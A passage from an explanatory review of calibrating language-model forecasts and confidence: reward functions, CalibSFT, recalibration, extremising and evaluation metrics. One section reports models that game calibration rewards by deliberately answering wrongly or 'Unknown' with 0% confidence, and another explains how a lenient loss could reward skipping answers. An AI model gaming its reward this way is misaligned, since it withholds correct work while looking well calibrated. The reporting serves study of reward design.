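| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax, a related algorithm, subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of the group's average. Both trained models in the table learned from the larger question set.

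Training gave any answer without a valid probability the worst possible loss, 1.0, while the evaluation gave it 0.25, the same loss as a forecast of 50%. Using 0.25 in training would be risky. An honest forecaster never expects a loss above 0.25, so it would gain nothing by giving an invalid answer. But a model that says 90% when the true chance is 40% has an expected loss of 0.49, and an invalid answer would cut that almost in half. Training could then teach an overconfident model to avoid answering, and the evaluation would count its invalid answers as 50% forecasts. A loss of 1.0 removes this incentive because no valid forecast can do worse.

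The researchers also simulated one-share bets against the market on all 1,265 questions, with trading costs of one cent per bet. The ReMax ensemble made $52 and o1 made $39. If the market prices were correct, any forecaster would expect to lose the $12.65 in costs, with a standard deviation of about $14 if the questions were independent. The profits suggest that the forecasts contained information the prices lacked, but it could be as simple as the market overpricing "yes" in general. In that case, a forecaster that gave every event the same low probability would also have made money.

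### Starting from a few high values

Wang and colleagues studied models that state confidence in their own answers. Before reinforcement learning, three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) stated confidence below 50% less than 5% of the time on mathematics problems, even though many of their answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the "confidence prior".

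Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with three methods that reward calibration, including RLCR, which adds a Brier term to the reward for correctness. During training, ECE fell from about 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, and the Brier score improved. But AUC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models' average confidence moved closer to their accuracy, while their confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This matches the pattern that the algebra predicts, though it was observed in confidence about answers rather than in forecasts of events.

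On average, eight rollouts of a question produced fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values. The forecasts therefore vary, but they can all lie close together at the high end. The position of the values matters more than their number. A model limited to multiples of five percentage points need never be more than 2.5 points from the right value, which adds at most about 0.0006 to its expected Brier score. A model that uses only 90%, 95% and 100% adds at least 0.25 whenever the true chance is 40%.

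The results on test problems were better than the training curves suggest. On eight sets of mathematics problems, four of the five methods tested had a higher AUC than the untrained model's 0.72, and RLCR's was 0.82. One possible reason is that most of the training runs discarded questions on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong, which left the questions where right and wrong answers are hardest to tell apart.

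### A supervised first stage

To widen the starting range, Wang and colleagues add a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers record the share of right answers.
2. Each answer gets a mixed target like the one Ma and colleagues use, halfway between that share and its own result. With a 60% success rate, the targets are again 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones.
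3. The researchers select equal numbers of answers for each of 100 target values, 34,900 answers in all.
4. The model learns to reproduce the target confidence on every answer, but learns the reasoning only from right answers.

With this first stage, the number of distinct values per question during reinforcement learning roughly doubled, and the entropy of the confidence values more than tripled. The table compares test results on mathematics. DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method, rewards reasoning and confidence separately. The effective number of values is the number of equally common values that would have the same entropy.

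| Method | Distinct values | Share at top three | Effective number | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 16 | 68% | 6.9 | 0.82 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 87 | 21% | 49.4 | 0.86 | 0.128 | 0.086 |
| DCPO | 16 | 81% | 4.4 | 0.78 | 0.147 | 0.122 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 73 | 42% | 27.1 | 0.85 | 0.128 | 0.104 |

AUC rose with the counts, so at least some of the new variation carried information. Repeating the RLCR runs with three seeds gave nearly the same AUC values, 0.82 and 0.86. A constant forecast equal to each problem set's accuracy would have an average Brier score of about 0.19. Relative to that baseline, RLCR's skill is 26% without the first stage and 34% with it.

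The result was weaker outside mathematics. On eight sets of general questions, CalibSFT made the model much less overconfident and improved RLCR's Brier score from 0.311 to 0.232. But assigning every question in a set the model's average accuracy on that set would have scored better, at about 0.206.

The extra values don't explain the whole gain either. When Wang and colleagues skipped the balancing in step 3, the first-stage model had an effective number of values of only 3.3, compared with 29.9 with balancing. Yet its AUC was slightly higher, at 0.82 against 0.80, and its Brier score was slightly better. The case for balancing therefore depends on the later reinforcement learning, where a wider range gives the algorithm more values to compare.

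Balancing also distorts confidence on easy problems, because it makes low targets as common as high ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model was right 95% of the time after the first stage, but its ECE had risen from 0.03 to 0.31. Training with RLCR brought the ECE back to 0.03.

Wang and colleagues prove that their targets preserve the right average. In the example with a 60% success rate, the average is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. If a model couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, training on these targets with a proper score would therefore favor a forecast of 60% every time. But the first stage trains the model to reproduce the written numbers, which it would do best by matching how often each one occurs. It would then give 80% for 60% of its answers and 30% for the rest, at random, and its Brier score would be 0.30 instead of 0.24. A Brier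 reward could later remove this noise through the second term of the advantage formula.

Scales with fewer steps did almost as well as finer ones. After CalibSFT and RLCR, AUC on mathematics was 0.80 with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", 0.84 with the numbers 0 to 9, and 0.86 with steps of either five percentage points or one. About 20 values were enough, as in Dai and Wang's comparison of scales.

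### Lowering the score by answering wrongly

A model that chooses its own answers can also reach a constant forecast by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues' model did this when they trained it on the Brier term alone. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do this on only part of a question set.

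They vary the weight k on the Brier term, so that the reward is

correct − k(c − correct)²,

where c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance a of being right, honest confidence earns a − ka(1 − a) on average. With k = 1, as in RLCR, this is a², which is never below zero. With k = 2 it is a(2a − 1), which is negative whenever a is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so giving up pays better on every question that the model is more likely than not to get wrong. If the researchers add the ordinary log score to the correctness reward instead, giving up pays below a chance of about 65%.

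They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, using HotpotQA questions with two source paragraphs removed at random. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

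With k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from the threshold. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would see nothing wrong with this. Reducing the weight of the log term to about 0.19 restored accuracy to the level of correctness-only training.

The choice among safe rewards also affects whether the remaining errors tend toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues order several proper rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence, and the trained models' errors mostly followed that order. Meeting the conditions for a safe reward doesn't guarantee good answers, though. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores met them all, but training with it on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, gave 33% accuracy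 on the easiest problems, compared with 53% after correctness-only training.

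## Restoring spread and checking that it carries information

Most users can't retrain a model to get more varied forecasts, so they can only process its answers or change how they collect them. Many of these methods increase the number of distinct forecasts, but not all of them help predict which events will happen.

### What recalibration can't do

Resolution depends on how a forecaster groups the questions, not on the number it attaches to each group. Replacing every stated value with a different one therefore leaves resolution unchanged. Giving two groups the same value merges them. If the groups hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the questions, and their events happen at rates f₁ and f₂, merging lowers resolution by

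w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂) × (f₁ − f₂)².

This is zero if the two rates are equal and positive otherwise, so merging can never raise resolution.

Recalibrating forecaster E by changing its 2% and 98% to C's 10% and 60% cuts its Brier score from 0.2116 to 0.15 and leaves its resolution at 0.060. Moving the constant forecaster B from 50% to the base rate of 30% lowers its score only from 0.25 to 0.21, and no further relabelling can improve it. Forecaster A, also constant, already predicts 30%, so relabelling cannot improve its score.

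Random jitter makes a constant forecaster look more varied. Suppose someone adds a random whole number of percentage points, from −5 to +5, to each of A's forecasts. A then uses 11 values, and the entropy of its forecasts rises from 0 to about 3.5 bits. Its Brier score worsens by the variance of the noise, to 0.211. But its measured resolution would average 0.011 by chance, so an evaluator who didn't correct for chance would report an improvement.

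Forecasts of real events show the same limit. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested several corrections on 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to earlier forecasts and outcomes, cut Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and its ECE from 0.104 to 0.034, but AUC stayed at 0.723. Isotonic regression gave an AUC of 0.724. It can merge different forecasts into one value, which can raise AUC slightly by turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties.

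Even the gain in calibration may not carry over to questions from another platform. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, the same kind of correction worsened Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251.

A method can raise resolution only by using information that the stated number leaves out. Asking for confidence on a 0–20 scale or adding a training stage such as CalibSFT changes what the model states, so the limit on relabelling doesn't apply. Users who can do neither may still find such information in the model's token probabilities, in repeated answers or in evidence about the question.

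### Weighting the digits

When a model writes "95%", it picks a 9 and then a 5, and it also gives some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues use those probabilities to compute a finer value:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d),

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose a model writes 95% for two film reviews. For the first, it gave the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.95 and 8 a probability of 0.05. For the second, the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.30. If the units digit was 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 both times, the formula gives 93.5% and 91%.

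The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the second depends on the first. Services that return token probabilities do so only for the text the model wrote, so a user can't see which units digits would have followed a different tens digit. The tens digit matters far more, so the error should be small. For forecasts of rare events, the model would also have to write 5% as "05".

On the study's film reviews, Qwen3-32B produced only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Weighting the digits produced at least 630 different values on each of the four sets of classification tasks, and 2,227 on one.

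The table gives averages over the four sets. Its two "area" columns refer to the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, with the least confident answers rejected first. Cost is relative to asking for the classification alone.

| Source of the confidence | Share at top five values | AUC | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
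| Agreement among four answers | 100% | 0.573 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.661 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 93% | 0.689 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Average stated confidence over four answers | 45% | 0.678 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Probability of the label's token | 0% | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence with weighted digits | 1% | 0.670 | not given | 0.736 | 1.7 |

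Weighting the digits raised AUC only from 0.661 to 0.670 and barely changed ECE, from 0.235 to 0.234. The area under the stepwise curve rose more, from 0.713 to 0.736, but part of that gain may come from how the evaluator draws the curve.

### Why interpolation reverses the ranking

When a model gives only a few distinct confidence values, the accuracy-rejection curve has few real points, and the evaluator must decide how to fill the gaps between them. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 85% to another 50, of which 25 are right. A user can keep all the answers and get 70% accuracy, or reject the less confident half and get 90%. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the user rejects everything.

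Linear interpolation joins these points with straight lines, which gives an area of 0.875 but assumes thresholds that the model doesn't provide. Stepwise interpolation holds accuracy at its last achieved level until the next real point, which gives 0.80.

Linear interpolation adds the most area for a collapsed forecaster. If a model reports the same confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time, its curve has only the two end points. Linear interpolation gives it an area of 0.85, while stepwise interpolation gives it 0.70, about what random confidence values would produce. This explains the reversal in the table. Agreement among four answers can take only a few values, and it ranks first of the five existing methods with linear interpolation and last with stepwise. The probability of the label's token takes many values, so its area is the same either way. Merdjanovska and colleagues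 recommend stepwise interpolation for this reason.

However, the stepwise area can increase without any new information. If a user of the 100 answers broke ties at random, accuracy would climb gradually between the real points, and the area would rise from 0.80 to about 0.84. Tie-breaking alone may also explain one of the paper's practical results. On the film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available threshold required rejecting 39.7%. With weighted digits, a user could reach 98% by rejecting 28.1%. But by a rough calculation from these figures, a user who rejected tied answers at random would reach 98% by rejecting about 26%.

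Random tie-breaking doesn't change AUC on average, because AUC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. The rise of 0.009 is therefore the better measure of what the weighted digits added, and it is small.

The method also needs token probabilities, which Merdjanovska and colleagues say are unavailable through services such as OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock. Even when available, they don't always help. Dai and colleagues had three open models reason about each event and answer yes or no, then used the probability of "yes" as the forecast. Compared with stated forecasts, AUC was almost the same for two models and slightly lower for the third. Brier scores were much worse, because reasoning first tends to push the probability of "yes" towards 0 or 1.

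### Averaging answers and pushing them outward

Averaging repeated answers can raise resolution by reducing noise. In tests by Dai and colleagues, averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B raised its AUC from 0.661 to 0.700 and lowered its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143. In *CHAIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less benefit with DeepSeek-V3, where averaging five forecasts lowered the Brier score only from 0.235 to 0.231 across eight question sets. Averaging can't remove errors that all the answers share, which may explain the difference.

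An average may also be too cautious. Suppose that an event has even odds, and two forecasters each have a different piece of evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen. Each says 80%, and so does their average, but someone who had both pieces would say 94%. Moving averaged forecasts away from the middle, known as extremising, can correct this. The usual formula is

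new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b,

with a above 1. Setting a = 2 and b = 0 squares the odds, which turns 80% (4 to 1) into 94% (16 to 1). But if both forecasters had the same piece of evidence, 80% would already be right. Rollouts of one model usually share much of their evidence, so this argument for extremising is weaker for them than for a human crowd.

Hedging by the model itself is a better reason. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater:

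1. Several agents search the news independently, and each gives a probability.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, looks for disagreements in their reasoning and runs further searches to settle them.
3. The supervisor gives a combined forecast.
4. Platt scaling pushes that forecast outward.

The supervisor runs searches because when Alur and colleagues asked a model only to read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it did substantially worse than a plain average, giving too much weight to outlying forecasts. The last step counters a tendency to hedge towards 50%, which might turn an 85% chance into a forecast of 60%. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes this tendency.

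The large gains reported from simple extremising must come from calibration, because extremising replaces each distinct forecast value with another distinct value. The table shows the effect of squaring the odds for three forecasters on the 200 questions. The first forecaster sorts the questions into the same two groups as C but hedges, giving 25% and 55% instead of 10% and 60%.

| Forecaster | Forecasts before | Forecasts after | Brier before | Brier after | Resolution |
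|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C with hedging | 25%, 55% | 10%, 60% | 0.165 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| E | 2%, 98% | 0.04%, 99.96% | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.060 |
| A | 30% | 16% | 0.210 | 0.231 | 0 |

The correction helps only the forecaster that was hedging. Real systems don't all hedge either, and Dai and colleagues found that the stated forecasts in their tests were overconfident. So a developer should estimate a and b from resolved questions rather than assume that forecasts need pushing outward.

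On 1,610 prediction-market questions, the AIA Forecaster did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two beat the market alone. This is better evidence that the system has information of its own. Recalibrating the market price could also have improved it, so the cleanest test would compare the combination with a recalibrated price.

### A calibrator that reads the question

Ordinary recalibration gives the same output for every question that received the same forecast. Dai and colleagues built a calibrator that can give such questions different outputs because it also uses their text. The calibrator is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with an added output layer. It takes a question and another model's forecast and produces a distribution over the event's probability, built from five beta distributions. The mean of this distribution is the new forecast, and its variance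 indicates the calibrator's uncertainty.

The calibrator can't learn that variance from outcomes alone. A beta distribution with parameters 30 and 20 and a much wider one with parameters 3 and 2 both average 60%, so they get the same log loss. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus, or of prices over time on Polymarket. They used 7,824 questions for training and 1,917 for choosing settings, all resolved before the test questions.

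| Method | Brier, Claude Sonnet 4 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4 | Brier, Qwen3-32B | AUC, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.158 | 0.661 |
| Average of repeated runs (3 for Claude, 10 for Qwen) | 0.143 | 0.736 | 0.143 | 0.700 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.142 | 0.661 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.724 | 0.137 | 0.662 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.732 | 0.135 | 0.684 |
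| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.133 | 0.686 |

For Claude, the calibrator lowered the Brier score by 0.021, but Platt scaling alone lowered it by 0.017. Unlike Platt scaling, the calibrator also raised AUC. For Qwen, plain averaging raised AUC more than the calibrator did.

It is less clear what the calibrator learned from the text. Without any initial forecast, it still reached an AUC of 0.650, close to the 0.655 of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B's stated forecasts. A model with a billion parameters and no access to news probably can't know much about individual events, so it may have learned which kinds of question tend to resolve yes, as the forecaster with only category rates did for ministers and football matches. The Kalshi results fit this explanation. The calibrator raised Qwen3-32B's AUC only from 0.651 to 0.658 there, compared with a rise from 0.661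 to 0.686 on the platforms where it had trained. It still improved the Kalshi Brier score from 0.238 to 0.228, whereas Platt scaling had made it worse.

### Judging evidence piece by piece

A forecasting agent normally reads all its evidence at once and writes a probability, which leaves room for habits such as hedging and rounding. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the final probability with Bayes' rule. The prior comes from past data where possible and otherwise from the model. The model then sees one piece of evidence at a time and reports how strongly that piece supports or opposes each possible answer. A fixed table converts these judgements into likelihoods.

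For an option that can be true or false, strong support means that the evidence is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, times as likely if the option is true as if it is false. At full weight, one such item moves a prior of 30% to 71%, and a second moves it to 93%. If the second item repeats the first, 93% is far too high, so LEAP keeps only one item from each underlying source.

The test set had 347 tasks, but only 157 were forecasts. The rest were look-up questions rewritten mainly as multiple choice. The baseline was the same model reading the same evidence in one prompt. LEAP lowered the Brier score for three of five models, most for Grok-4.20-Fast (0.297 to 0.192) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.274 to 0.210). The score barely changed for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and got slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.2.

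Chen and colleagues used 60 of the tasks to check whether the prior or the extra computing explained the gain for GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline's Brier score was 0.269. When they gave the baseline LEAP's prior and averaged two answers, which used about as many tokens as LEAP, the score fell to 0.250. LEAP itself scored 0.206. Without the prior, it scored 0.281, worse than the baseline.

The metrics don't include resolution or AUC, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from better separation. ECE halved on the 60 tasks, which suggests that better calibration contributed. Accuracy rose for all five models, so LEAP probably also improved their choice between answers.

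*CHAIN* does report resolution. The system extracts facts from documents and links them by whether one causes, enables or prevents another. It looks for chains of links that lead to the outcome, discards chains that overlap too much, and combines the rest into a probability. For example, one supporting chain with a strength of 0.3 and no opposing chains gives 65%. The final forecast mixes the chain-based probability with the language model's own estimate, giving the chains at most 60% of the weight. When DeepSeek-V3 was the forecaster, the system found no usable chain for 49% of the questions and used the model's estimate alone.

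Liu and colleagues compared CHAIN with the same models answering directly, without documents. The figures are averages over three older models and eight sets of 128 questions.

| | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.253 |
| CHAIN | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.202 |

Better calibration accounts for about 0.031 of the improvement in the Brier score, and higher resolution for about 0.019. The researchers calculated resolution within each set before averaging, so differences in base rates between the sets can't have produced the gain in resolution.

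Chance could have produced some of the rise in resolution. With 128 questions and a base rate near 50%, uninformative forecasts have an average resolution of 0.018 if they fill ten bins and 0.008 if they fill five. If CHAIN filled all ten bins and the direct answers only five, the extra bins could therefore explain up to about half of the rise.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the rise came from the chains and how much from having documents. Liu and colleagues report better Brier scores than other systems that retrieve documents, but they don't report resolution for that comparison. The source of the documents mattered too. CHAIN lowered DeepSeek-V3's Brier score from 0.244 to 0.179 on the four sets that supplied documents, but only from 0.244 to 0.219 on the other four.

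### The acceptance test

A developer who has changed a forecasting system should test the old and new versions on the same questions, none of which were used to design or fit the change. The change has restored useful spread if resolution within categories rises, AUC rises and the Brier score falls. The table shows why all three measures are necessary. The third row uses the questions about ministers and football matches from the section on baselines, and the questions in the other rows all belong to one category.

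| Change | Distinct values | Resolution within categories | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate E | 2 → 2 | 0.060 → 0.060 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.212 → 0.150 |
| Add jitter to A | 1 → 11 | 0 → 0, apart from chance | about 0.50 | 0.210 → 0.211 |
| Give A the category rates | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.210 → 0.170 |
| Split C's 60% group into 40% and 80% | 2 → 3 | 0.060 → 0.076 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.150 → 0.134 |

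Only the last change passes. Recalibration and category rates both improve the Brier score, and category rates also improve the pooled AUC, but neither helps separate questions of the same kind. Jitter can raise measured resolution by chance, so the evaluator should correct for this and use the permutation test.

Evaluators should recalibrate the old version before the comparison, using separate questions to fit the correction. Otherwise they would credit the new version with an improvement that they could have got by adjusting the old version's forecasts with two fitted parameters. Most of the calibrator's gain for Claude could have been achieved this way.

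The developer can also check whether the new values within each old group are related to the outcomes. For the split of C's 60% group, the chi-square statistic is 13.3 with one degree of freedom, so values unrelated to the outcomes would separate the questions this well less than once in a thousand tries. If the new values within an old group are unrelated to the outcomes, the developer should merge them again.

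A change that raises resolution and AUC but worsens the Brier score may still be worth keeping, because the new forecasts, like E's, may only need recalibrating. The developer can recalibrate them on one set of resolved questions and then repeat the test on another.
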